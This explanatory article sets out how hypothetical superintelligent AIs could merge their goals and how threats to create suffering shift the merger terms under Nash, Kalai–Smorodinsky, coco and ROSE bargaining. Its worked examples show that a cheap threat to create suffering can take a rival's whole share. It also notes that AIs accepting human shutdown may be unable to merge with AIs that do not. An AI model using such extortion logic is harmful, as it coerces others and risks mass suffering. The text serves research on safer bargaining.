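# Threats to Create Disvalue as Bargaining Leverage Between Superintelligent Rivals

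## What a merger of rival AIs is and where threats enter

A superintelligent agent is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Theorists studying how such agents might interact usually assume each has a fairly stable set of goals. Two superintelligent agents with different goals would compete for the same matter and energy. They could fight over it, divide it and stay apart, or merge. In a merger, they would pursue a combination of their goals together instead of competing. Writers on AI have discussed such mergers since at least 2008, mostly as a hopeful alternative to war.

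The terms of a merger depend on what each agent would face without one, and an agent can try to make that prospect worse for its rival. It might make a disvalue threat, which is a conditional commitment to create something the rival abhors, such as mass suffering, unless the rival makes a concession. The threatener wants a larger share of the merged agent's efforts and may have no interest in suffering.

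All of this concerns possible future agents, since no existing AI systems are known to have merged their objectives in this way. Current experiments are far more modest. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses prompts that tell language-model agents which threats to take seriously. One prompt tells the agent to ignore a child who threatens to ban a parent from watching television, and to give in to threats that are severe and credible enough. According to *Convergence and Compromise* (August 2025), an essay by the research group Forethought on how good the long-run future could be, there is very little public writing on threats, partly because learning about the topic can itself make threats more likely.

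### Describing goals with numbers

Theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Saying that an AI "wants" paperclips means that its utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes with more paperclips, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

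*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) informally describes a value system as a list of weights. In its example, an outcome has only four features anyone might care about: happiness, knowledge, complexity and the number of paperclips. Someone who cares only about happiness has the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), while another person might have (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). Suppose a change in the world adds two units of happiness, removes one of knowledge, adds one of complexity and adds four paperclips. Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 2 for the first person and 1.97 for the second. A paperclip maximiser, with all its weight on the last feature, would score it at 4.

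Weights can also be negative, and the rest of the subject depends on this. An agent with zero weight on suffering is indifferent to it, while an agent with a negative weight counts a world with suffering and nothing to offset it as worse than an empty world. Disvalue for an agent is any outcome it counts as worse than nothing happening, which is different from the mere absence of something good. Critics doubt that advanced AI systems will have explicit utility functions, so these functions are best read as a simplification that makes bargaining between unlike agents tractable.

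### Why rivals might merge

Wei Dai (2008) set out an early version of the idea in *trade or merge?*, a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they escape some of these costs, but managers and staff who pursue their own ends become a lasting expense. Dai argued that AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their two utility functions, then handing it all their information and assets. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goals, which seemed to Dai much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. A whole society of AIs might voluntarily combine into one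 agent by repeating this step.

Two months later, Dai (2008) pointed out in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two agents who are each rational by standard decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational agent and yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one. For example, two agents might both want a single object that they cannot divide, and each would accept a coin toss but not a rule that always gives the object to the other. An agent that maximises one fixed utility function never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, so it has no reason of its own to toss the coin. The weighted average is therefore a convenient model of a merger, but real agents may not choose it. Dai later raised a worry about competition in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*: an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it would seemingly be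 unable to merge with one that does not.

Scott Alexander called the same arrangement a "values handshake" in an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) released as audio. He imagined an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Each has good reasons not to fight. The loser may be wiped out. Both would put resources into weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and the winner might be left too weak to resist a third party. A losing superintelligence might also do terrible damage before it is defeated. And if both can predict who would win, they don't need a war to find out.

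Alexander proposed that both AIs rewrite themselves into a successor that pursues their values in proportion to their strength, or to their chance of military victory. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, the successor pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. These proportions are the merger weights, which set how much each party's goals count in the combined objective. Alexander preferred this to a treaty that gives each side its own territory, because a merged agent can put every resource to its best use without further trading and present a united front to outsiders.

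Tomasik had earlier arrived at a similar rule for human factions as well as AIs, citing the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that roughly matches their odds of winning to a war. Tomasik acknowledged that the result is not fair, because those with more power get more of what they want in a compromise.

A merger is not always worth having. Tomasik noted that if two agents' goals exclude each other completely and both are risk-neutral, a guaranteed two-thirds share is worth no more to an agent than a two-thirds chance of everything. The agents would then gain from merging only by avoiding the costs of a fight. An agent whose satisfaction grows faster than its resources might prefer the gamble. For example, if value rises with the square of the matter an agent controls, an even chance of all the matter is worth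 twice as much as half of it for certain.

### What happens without a deal

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the role of threats. Agents A and B each hold half of all resources, and each half is worth 0.5 to its holder. A merger is worth 1.2 in total, which the two can divide freely. The extra 0.2 might arise as in one of Tomasik's cases, where one party mostly needs planets for their metal, the other mostly needs stars for their energy, and each gives up what it needs less. B abhors suffering, while A is indifferent to it.

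"Divide freely" is a strong assumption. It means that each unit of value A gives up becomes a full unit for B. Real goals may not allow this, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties would get without a deal. Here it is 0.5 for each, because each would keep its half and use it alone. (In Alexander's story the disagreement point is a war, and the payoffs are the odds of winning it.) Neither agent has a reason to accept less than 0.5, so the possible bargains run from 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B to 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. Nothing in the set-up so far favours either agent, so an even split of 0.6 each is the natural guess.

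Now suppose A convinces B that, without a deal, B will end up well below 0.5. Terms that B would have turned down before are now better than its alternative. A's alternative has not changed, so the range of acceptable bargains widens only in A's favor. A has made refusal worse for B without gaining resources or abilities. The same reasoning holds if the step also worsens A's no-deal outcome, provided that B loses more than A does. How far the division moves depends on the rule the parties use to choose among the bargains both would accept.

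Tomasik saw that relative strength alone does not determine the terms of a merger. In his example, a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, which suggests a split of two-thirds to one-third. But if staples can be made with room for paperclips inside them, the staple maximiser can offer to include paperclips in return for more than a third. This leverage comes from offering a benefit, whereas a threat uses harm. Tomasik's scale leaves no room for threats because it sets losing the contest at 0 and winning it at 100, so the worst that can happen to a party is to get nothing. For an agent that places negative weight on something, some outcomes fall below zero.

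### Threats, warnings, offers and walking away

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an ethical analysis of threats between states, defines a threat as an act by which one party tells another that it will intentionally bring about or allow some harm unless the other does or refrains from doing something. Someone who makes a threat commits to making the harm happen, while someone who gives a warning only predicts it. In an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson, a dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her, but if he says that he will do it intentionally, he is threatening her.

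The difference between a warning and a threat can be hard for outsiders to see when the parties are AIs. Suppose that A's ordinary industry causes suffering as a by-product and that A tells B so. This is a warning, and if B then gives A resources to switch to a less harmful but more resource-intensive process, the trade is much like paying a polluter to pollute less. Tomasik describes deals of this sort, in which agents opposed to suffering give up stars and planets so that others will use algorithms that do not suffer. If A had chosen the harmful process in order to be compensated for stopping, the same statement would be a threat.

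An offer promises the other party something better than the disagreement point and leaves that point unchanged. Schelling (1980) noted that the recipient of a promise can release the promiser from it, whereas a threat works only if its target cannot release the threatener, since the target would do so at once. He also observed that once a threat fails, the commitment is the only remaining reason to carry it out. Both sides would then like to undo the commitment, though they may disagree about how.

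Schelling thought that a threatener should visibly prefer not to carry out the penalty, because otherwise the target will expect the harm whatever it does. Robert Nozick objected that a threatener may secretly hope for resistance, as a pretext for doing what it wanted to do anyway. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* sensibly concludes that the reluctance that matters is the reluctance the threatener manages to convey. In the running example, A can easily convey reluctance, because creating suffering would use up resources that A wants for other things and would bring it nothing in itself. B can therefore readily believe that A would stop if B conceded.

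Walking away is different from making a threat. If B declines a merger and keeps its half, A is disappointed but still has its 0.5. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) draws a similar distinction when labelling bargaining messages. An agent that merely says the negotiation may fail, or that it is prepared for the fallback outcome, has not made a threat, but an agent that explicitly uses the fallback as leverage has. This definition is broader than the one that matters for mergers, since a party who says "more, or I leave" is using the fallback as leverage without taking away anything the other would otherwise have had.

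Forethought's test for extortion, in a story where Alice extorts Bob, is whether Bob would regard the world as better if Alice had never been in the picture. This test is too demanding for rivals who share one pool of resources, because A would have had everything if B had never existed. A better baseline is what each agent would do if it had no hope of influencing the other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of compromise between agents who do not bargain with each other, gives two formal candidates for the disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal. One is the equilibrium in which each agent does the best it can for its own goals, given what it expects of the others. The other is the "threat point", at which the agents choose their no-deal actions to improve their bargaining position. A standard bargaining rule that starts from the threat point can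 lead to results worse than an equilibrium, so a party can lose by being drawn into bargaining. By the better baseline, the war in Alexander's story is an ordinary fallback if each AI would attack for the sake of the territory, and a threat if an AI would attack only to have something to bargain with.

The baseline is easier to state than to enforce. In a note to *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought points out that existing legal systems prohibit many threats, including extortion and blackmail, but not every threat to destroy value. It takes this as a sign that an objective line excluding all such threats may be very hard to draw.

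### Destroying what a rival wants and creating what it abhors

A can lower B's no-deal payoff in two ways. It can attack what B values, for instance by ruining B's half of the resources. B can lose at most 0.5 this way, which leaves it at zero. Or A can use some of its own half to create what B abhors. B still has its resources, but its payoff now includes a negative term, and the set-up allows the total to fall below zero.

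In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things that Bob does not value at all. She could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to withhold some good that she could easily provide. Forethought finds these last two threats less worrying, because a threat to cause harm generally seems to give more leverage for the same sacrifice by the threatener.

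Suffering is the standard example of disvalue because many value systems count it as bad and an agent with other goals may not care about it either way. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. In a large enough population, the suffering of a small fraction would meet this definition.

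## How a threat by one side changes the terms of a merger

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule for choosing among the bargains that both parties would accept. A party's gain from a bargain is its payoff under that bargain minus its payoff at the disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the bargain that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, (*a* − *a₀*) × (*b* − *b₀*), where *a* and *b* are the payoffs under the bargain and *a₀* and *b₀* are the payoffs at the disagreement point.

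In one of Tomasik's examples, deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, are racing to control the first AI of general human ability. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat 0. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 to each. A compromise that keeps the animals the ecologists care about most might be worth 60 to each side, so each gains 10 over fighting and the product of the gains is 100. Suppose, for illustration, that another compromise were worth 68 to the ecologists and 53 to the welfarists. Its total is slightly higher, but the gains are 18 and 3 and their product is 54, so the Nash rule, which maximizes this product, selects the first compromise. Tomasik also applied the rule to an 80–20 balance of power, where the stronger side can expect 80 from fighting and will not settle for less.

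### What the rule assumes

Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The parties never settle on a bargain when another one would be better for both (efficiency).
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they get equal payoffs (symmetry).
- Expressing one party's utilities in different units, or moving their zero, does not change the bargain (scale independence).
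- If the parties would choose a certain bargain from a long menu, they still choose it from a shorter menu that includes it, as long as the disagreement point is the same (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

He also assumed that the parties know each other's preferences, that they can agree to lotteries over bargains, and that the deal binds them.

The proof starts by changing the units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the bargain with the largest product is (1, 1), which scale independence permits. No available bargain can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave that other bargain would have a product above 1, but 1 is the largest product available. The proof then compares the real menu with a larger, symmetrical one that contains every real option and extends exactly to the line where payoffs add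 up to 2. Efficiency and symmetry together require the parties to choose (1, 1) from the larger menu. The real menu only leaves out options other than (1, 1), so the parties choose (1, 1) from it too.

None of the four conditions concerns how the disagreement point came about, so the result is the same whether A deliberately worsened B's no-deal payoff or B had bad luck. The threat matters only if the parties use the threatened outcome as the disagreement point, which requires B to believe A and be willing to bargain on that basis. If they instead use the outcome where each side simply pursues its own goals, the threat has no effect, because A's goals give it no reason to cause suffering.

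The parties must also agree about what would happen without a deal. Dai gave an example of how differing beliefs can block a merger. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. An attempt to open it costs a dollar, which each AI could instead spend on something it values at 2. Each values the contents at 3 and is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Apart, each expects 2.7 from trying its own combination. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this, so they refuse to merge. Rivals who disagree about the likely result of a war or a threat face a similar problem, because each would calculate a different fair division.

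### The split when value can be divided freely

The Nash rule is simple in the earlier example, where A and B each have 0.5 without a deal and can freely divide a merger worth 1.2.

Call the total *T*. However the agents divide it, their two gains add up to *T* − *a₀* − *b₀*. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal: 6 × 4 is 24, but 5 × 5 is 25. So each agent gets its no-deal payoff plus half of the surplus, which is whatever the merger adds to the two no-deal payoffs. For A, this comes to:

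*a* = *a₀* + (*T* − *a₀* − *b₀*) / 2 = (*T* + *a₀* − *b₀*) / 2

A gets half of the total, plus half of the difference between its no-deal payoff and B's. B gets the rest. If both no-deal payoffs fell by the same amount, the split would not change.

Without threats, the formula gives an even split of (1.2 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.6 each. The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose A commits that, if talks fail, it will spend 0.01 of all resources, a fiftieth of its own half, on creating something B abhors. Suppose also that B would give up a full unit of value, 100 times what A spends, to prevent this. A's no-deal payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and B's falls from 0.5 to −0.5. A's share of the merger is now (1.2 + 0.49 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.095, and B's is 0.105. Each agent gains 0.605 over its new no-deal payoff, as the rule requires.

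A has spent nothing, because it would use the 0.01 only if talks failed. Nobody has created any suffering, and the merged agent still produces 1.2 units of value, so an outsider who looked only at total output would see nothing wrong. But B's share has fallen from half of the total to less than a tenth, and B is worse off than if it had never met A, when it would have had 0.5. An agent can ordinarily refuse a bad bargain and keep what it has. A's threat removes that option, and B accepts 0.105 because the alternative is −0.5.

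In general, the formula implies that if A would spend *c* to carry out a threat that harms B by *h*, the threat moves (*h* − *c*) / 2 from B to A. Each extra unit of harm to B gives A another half a unit, and A gains from the threat whenever *h* exceeds *c*. The table below extends the illustration to threats of other sizes, still with a harm of 100 for every unit A spends.

| Resources A commits | A without a deal | B without a deal | A with a deal | B with a deal |
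|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.002 | 0.498 | 0.3 | 0.699 | 0.501 |
| 0.005 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.848 | 0.353 |
| 0.010 | 0.490 | −0.5 | 1.095 | 0.105 |
| 0.015 | 0.485 | −1.0 | 1.200 | 0 |

A commitment of just 0.002 takes away nearly everything B stood to gain from the merger. Anything larger leaves B worse off than if it had never met A. In the last row, the formula alone would give A more than 1.2 and B less than zero. But the merged agent could push B below zero only by creating what B abhors, which would do nothing for A, so the division stops at 1.2 for A and 0 for B, and a worse threat would gain A nothing more.

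### From payoffs to merger weights

To merge, the parties must agree on a pair of payoffs and build a successor that will produce them. In Dai's proposal, the successor maximises a weighted average of the two utility functions. In a paper on cooperation between civilisations that can't contact one another, Oesterheld similarly concluded that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the participants' utility functions to get the full gains from trade.

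A simple case shows why the weights must be the same everywhere. Suppose one part of a joint project gives up two units of B's payoff for each unit it adds to A's, while another part gives up only one. If the first part produces one unit less for A, B gains two units. The second part can then replace A's lost unit by giving up one unit of B's payoff. A has what it had before and B is one unit better off, so the original arrangement was wasteful.

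The efficient bargains form a curve, called the frontier, on a graph with A's payoff on one axis and B's on the other. The Nash rule picks one point on the frontier, and the successor's weights must lead it to choose the same point. We can find those weights from A's gain *G* and B's gain *H* at the Nash point, and from a very small step along the frontier that adds *x* to A's payoff and takes *y* from B's.

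1. The step changes the product *G* × *H* by approximately *xH* − *yG*. At the largest product, small steps make no difference, so *xH* = *yG*, which is the same as *x*/*G* = *y*/*H*.
2. The step changes the successor's weighted sum by (A's weight × *x*) − (B's weight × *y*). At the successor's favourite point, this change is also zero.
3. Both statements hold at the same point if A's weight is proportional to 1/*G* and B's weight is proportional to 1/*H*.

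Each party's merger weight is proportional to 1 / (payoff − disagreement payoff), so the party that gains less from the deal gets the larger weight. When A's threat worsens B's no-deal outcome, B gains more from any deal, and B's weight goes down.

Suppose, for example, that the efficient bargains form a curved frontier on which the squares of the two payoffs add up to 1. One party can get 1 while the other gets 0, or each can get about 0.71. A frontier bulges outward like this when the parties' goals are not complete opposites, as Tomasik argued is true of the ecologists and the welfarists. A successor with given weights will choose the point on this curve where the payoffs are in the same ratio as the weights.

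With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the two sides are in the same position, so each has a weight of 50% and a payoff of 0.71. If A threatens to give up 0.01 to reduce B's payoff by 1, the disagreement point moves to (−0.01, −1). The product of the two sides' gains over that point is largest at payoffs of about 0.86 for A and 0.50 for B, where A gains 0.87 and B gains 1.50. The weights are proportional to the reciprocals of these gains, 1.14 and 0.67, so A's weight rises to about 63%.

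A's threat here is the same size as the one that cut B's payoff from 0.6 to 0.105 when value could move freely, but on the curved frontier it cuts B's payoff only from 0.71 to 0.50. As the mix shifts towards A, each further unit for A takes more from B, so the product of their gains peaks sooner. Larger threats bring A diminishing returns for the same reason. If A threatened ten times as much, moving the disagreement point to (−0.1, −10), A's weight would rise to about 90%, but its payoff would rise only from 0.86 to 0.99, leaving it little more to gain. B's payoff would fall from 0.50 to about 0.11.

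### When weights cannot fix the split

Weights alone cannot make the successor choose a particular compromise in the first example, where the frontier is a straight line because each unit taken from A becomes a unit for B. A successor with a weight of 51% on A's goals would give everything to A, since every transfer to A raises its weighted sum, and one with 51% on B's goals would give everything to B. With equal weights, it would be indifferent between all possible divisions, including 0.6 each.

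The weight formula does not help here because the agents' gains are equal both before the threat (0.1 each) and after it (0.605 each). It gives 50–50 weights both times, even though B's payoff falls by more than four-fifths, so the weights alone do not show the effect of the threat. When the frontier is almost straight, the weights do determine an outcome, but a tiny change in them moves it a long way.

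The same difficulty underlies Dai's point that rational agents may refuse to merge into a rational successor. If a paperclip AI and a staple AI each need at least 60% of the accessible universe to succeed at all, a successor that maximised the sum of their scores would pursue whichever goal had even slightly better odds, so the other AI would not agree to the merger.

One solution is for the parties to bargain over the odds of a lottery that chooses the weights. In the illustration with A and B, a fair coin could decide whether the successor pursues A's goals alone or B's goals alone. Each agent would then expect half of 1.2, which is 0.6. After A's threat, the lottery would still give all the weight to one agent, but it would have to choose A with a probability of 1.095 / 1.2, or about 91%.

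Alternatively, the parties could write the division into the successor, for instance by having it devote a fixed share of its output to each goal. Such a successor would not simply maximise a weighted sum, and it would lose some flexibility. If one goal later became much easier to serve, the fixed shares might stop the successor from shifting resources in a way that would benefit both parties. The parties have less need for fixed shares if their own goals have diminishing returns, because the frontier then curves and weights can pick out a point on it.

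### Why a weight means little without a scale

Even on a curved frontier, a weight such as 63% depends on the scale chosen for each agent's utility function, which has nothing to do with bargaining strength. Multiplying every number in a utility function by ten changes none of the agent's choices, including its choices between lotteries.

Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten in the curved illustration raises A's payoff under the deal from 0.864 to 8.64 and makes its gain ten times as large. The Nash rule still selects the same bargain, since multiplying every product of the two sides' gains by ten does not change which is largest. But A's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain, so it falls from 63% to about 15%. The successor behaves exactly as before because the smaller weight offsets the larger utilities.

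Saying that two AIs merged "60–40" is therefore incomplete without saying how each side's utilities were measured. If someone measures each party's payoff in units of its own gain from the deal, both gains equal 1 and the weights are 50–50 no matter what either party threatened. The rise from 50% to 63% is meaningful only because the scale was the same before and after the threat. Payoffs show a threat's effect more clearly than weights do, as long as one compares each party's payoff before and after the threat, and not with its rival's.

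The calculation with freely divisible value uses a common unit, but no one has to judge whose satisfaction matters more. The unit comes from the rate of exchange between the agents, since giving up one unit for A produces one unit for B. The claim that B counts a harm 100 times as heavily compares how much B wants to avoid the harm with how much B wants the goods that the same resources could have produced.

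### The button that destroys half of a rival's utility

In June 2017, LessWrong users discussed how the power to harm would affect a merger. The discussion was on a post that grew out of *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, which is about how an AI could safely accept another program as its successor. One participant claimed that a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximiser would merge at once if both reasoned correctly, to avoid a wasteful arms race or war. If a war would destroy a certain amount, the participant argued, it would be better to merge and spend half that amount on paperclips.

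Another participant objected that if the paperclip maximiser gets more from the merger when it is harder to fight, it has a reason to build weapons and defences, which starts the arms race that the merger was supposed to avoid. The first participant replied that the paperclip maximiser wouldn't need to build anything, because the parties would take the possibility of an arms race and its predicted losses into account while bargaining. If the paperclip maximiser had a button that could destroy half of the other side's utility, the merged AI would give paperclips a higher priority.

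The Nash rule supports the remark about the button. On the curved frontier, if each side expects 0.5 without a deal, each has a weight of 50% and a payoff of 0.71. If A has a button that would halve B's no-deal payoff to 0.25 without hurting A, A's weight rises to about 56%, and the payoffs become 0.79 for A and 0.62 for B. A gains this without pressing the button, as long as B expects that A would press it if talks failed. On a straight frontier, the button would change the shares but leave the weights equal.

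The reply about the arms race is less convincing. If both sides know exactly what weapons each could build, and what a war would do, they can bargain as though the weapons already existed. If they don't know, each has a reason to exaggerate. The second participant also made this objection, and compared such exaggeration to a state parading fake missiles. The first participant suggested that a party could promise a larger share in return for proof of a hidden advantage, but conceded that bargaining between AIs was a very hard problem about which almost nothing was known. An agent that cannot prove what it could build may have to build it, which uses up resources even if the two sides reach a deal.

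## What changes when both sides can threaten, and under other merger rules

So far only A has been able to make threats. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier bargaining rule to cases where both parties can. The negotiation has two stages. First, each party binds itself to an action it will take if the talks fail. Then they bargain, and the disagreement point is the outcome those two actions would produce together. Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the bargain, even if carrying it out would be disastrous for both.

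The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this bargaining with variable threats. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes them at length. When threats are fixed, the situation itself determines what happens without a deal, as when two AIs would go to war over territory whatever either of them threatened.

Nash made the strong assumption that the parties are bound by their first-stage choices. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, let each party decide whether to bind itself and found that with two parties the result stays essentially the same. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, consider enforcing threats a real problem in Nash's one-off game but a much smaller one when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. A merger is closer to the one-off case,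 since the two agents negotiate once and then become one.

### The threat stage as a contest over a difference

When the parties can divide value freely, A's share is half of the total plus half of *a₀* − *b₀*, the difference between A's and B's no-deal payoffs. Threats don't change the total, so in the first stage A tries to make this difference as large as possible and B tries to make it as small as possible. Any gain for A in the final bargain is an equal loss for B, so the first stage is a zero-sum game, even though the negotiation as a whole is not. Each party cares about its no-deal payoff only relative to the other's, so A will lower its own by 1 if that lowers B's by 2.

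If value isn't freely divisible, the parties no longer compete over a simple difference in payoffs. Their interests in the first stage are still opposed, because every bargain lies on the frontier, where a better point for one is worse for the other. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Nash showed that his two-party game always has exactly one threat point. In the paper's example, the threat point gives one party −3 and the other 2, and neither could get a better bargain by switching threats.

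The running example shows how two threats combine. All the numbers in it are still invented. Suppose A commits an amount of resources *rA*, and each unit of it would do B a harm of *mA*. B commits *rB*, and each unit would do A a harm of *mB*. The multipliers *mA* and *mB* are harm-to-cost ratios: the target's loss if a threat is carried out, divided by what carrying it out costs the threatener. Each party starts from 0.5, pays for its own threat and suffers from the other's:

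*a₀* = 0.5 − *rA* − *mB* × *rB*

*b₀* = 0.5 − *rB* − *mA* × *rA*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (*mA* − 1) × *rA* − (*mB* − 1) × *rB*. Half of this difference moves from B to A in the bargain, so A's share changes by:

((*mA* − 1) × *rA* − (*mB* − 1) × *rB*) / 2

The 1 comes off each ratio because a threatener's own costs weaken its position.

Suppose both ratios are 100 and each party commits 0.01. The two terms cancel, so the merger is still worth 0.6 to each party, as it was without threats. But each party's no-deal payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.01 − 1 = −0.51. If the talks broke down, the two parties would together lose 2.22 compared with merging, instead of 0.2.

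The two sides also have no reason to stop at 0.01. When only A could threaten, committing about 0.012 was enough to win the whole merger. When both can threaten, each can improve its share by committing slightly more than the other, until both have committed everything they own. The deal is then still worth 0.6 to each, but failing to reach it would leave each at −50.

Small differences in the ratios matter more as the commitments grow. If A's ratio is 100 and B's is 60, and each commits 0.01, the merger is worth 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B. If each commits all it has, the formula would move 10 units from B to A, far more than the merger is worth, so A takes everything even though B's threats are 60% as effective as A's.

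An agent is in the worst position when it abhors something and its rival abhors nothing. Suppose B can only threaten to destroy A's resources, using up one unit of its own for each unit it destroys. Then *mB* is 1, the second term in the formula is zero, and B has no counter-threat. If A commits 0.01, A gets 1.095 and B gets 0.105, the same as when B made no threats. Better weapons would help B only up to a point, because an agent that abhors nothing, such as a paperclip maximiser, can't lose more than it has. If B could destroy all of A's remaining resources without using up any of its own, the no-deal payoffs would be 0 for A and −0.5 for B, and A would still get 0.85 of the 1.2.

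### Do other bargaining rules help?

Replacing Nash's rule with another does not necessarily remove the trouble. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative that drops the last of Nash's four conditions, the one about longer and shorter menus. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. If the parties can make side payments of any size, the most either could gain is the entire surplus, so their gains are equal and the result is the Nash split. Kalai and Kalai report that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide under these conditions.

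A merger doesn't quite meet the conditions, because B can't hand over more than the merger produces. With A's threat of 0.01, A could gain at most 1.2 − 0.49 = 0.71, while B could gain up to 1.21, by going from −0.5 to 0.71. Giving each the same fraction of its maximum gain leaves A with about 0.94 and B with about 0.26. This rule therefore gives B somewhat more than Nash's does, but a threat ten times as large would raise A's share to 1.14.

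Kalai and Kalai propose the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. To calculate it, they split every pair of payoffs into their average and half of their difference. Payoffs of 40 and 200, for example, become 120 for each party, plus −80 for one and +80 for the other. The averages form a game in which both parties want the same thing, and the half-differences form a zero-sum game. A party's coco value is the best result available in the first game plus what that party can secure in the second. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that both parts are quick to compute.

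Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. The first seller earns $1 on each sale and the second earns $2. Together they earn the most, $240, if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. In the zero-sum game, both go to the beach, where the first earns $50 and the second $100, so half the difference is $25 in the second's favor. The coco value is therefore $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second, which they can reach by going to separate places and having the second pay the first $55. Neither seller is coercing the other, because each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so the fallback is ordinary competition.

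The coco value can reward a party for being able to do harm. In another of their examples, one player can make a sacrifice that costs her $1 and brings the other player $3. Under the coco value, she makes the sacrifice and he pays her $2, leaving each with $1. Now suppose, as an illustration, that she could also spend $1 to make him lose $11. Half the difference between their payoffs from this option is $5, so her coco value rises to $6 and his falls to −$4. He now pays her $7 for a sacrifice worth $3 to him, because she has a harmful option that she doesn't want to use.

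For A and B, the coco value is half of 1.2 plus half of (*a₀* − *b₀*), the same as the Nash formula, including the threat term. Threats still matter with more parties. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) defines a value for any number of players that accounts for their ability to threaten one another. For two players, it equals Kalai and Kalai's value.

Kalai and Kalai prove that their value is the only one that meets six conditions, and one of these largely explains why it rewards threats. It requires that losing an option never makes a party better off. This is harmless for most options, since a party that learns a new skill shouldn't get less for it. But the condition applies equally to an option to build something and an option to torture someone. A rule that gives no reward for options like torture has to break at least one of the six conditions, and this one is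 the obvious candidate.

Weights set by the odds of victory, as in Alexander's values handshake, seem to avoid the problem. If A and B are equally likely to win a war, each expects half of what the merger produces, or 0.6, and making A's threat more harmful doesn't change those odds. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, studied a similar arrangement formally. If the two parties can't agree, a fair coin decides which of them chooses the outcome, within a reasonable restriction. The winner would choose whatever suits it best, so the power to harm the other party doesn't affect the fallback.

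In a real war, the ability to create disvalue might strengthen a superintelligence's bargaining position without improving its odds of winning. Alexander remarked that a losing superintelligence could do terrible damage before its defeat. Suppose that the war is costless, that the winner takes resources worth 1, and that A, if beaten, could still inflict a harm of 0.4. Victory is then worth only 0.6 to B, and its expected payoff from an even fight falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the two bargain from these payoffs by the Nash rule, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.5, although their odds of winning haven't changed. The odds of victory are a good guide to the fallback only if a loser can't carry out its threats. That assumption fits disvalue threats badly, because B's victory wouldn't undo suffering that A had already set in motion.

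### A rule designed to resist threats

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, has made the most developed attempt at a better rule. In the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor observes that in the contest behind the coco value, each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other side's. This is a strange goal for a paperclip maximiser, which has no use for a rival's misery except as leverage.

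In 2022 Diffractor proposed a replacement, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. The calculation assumes that one party moves first, against an opponent that does whatever is best for itself. The first mover offers the opponent just enough to beat its best alternative and keeps the rest. Then the parties swap places, and each one's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

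Without threats, B's best alternative to a merger is worth 0.5. If A moves first, it offers B slightly more than 0.5 and keeps about 0.7. If B moves first, the figures are reversed, so the average is 0.6 each.

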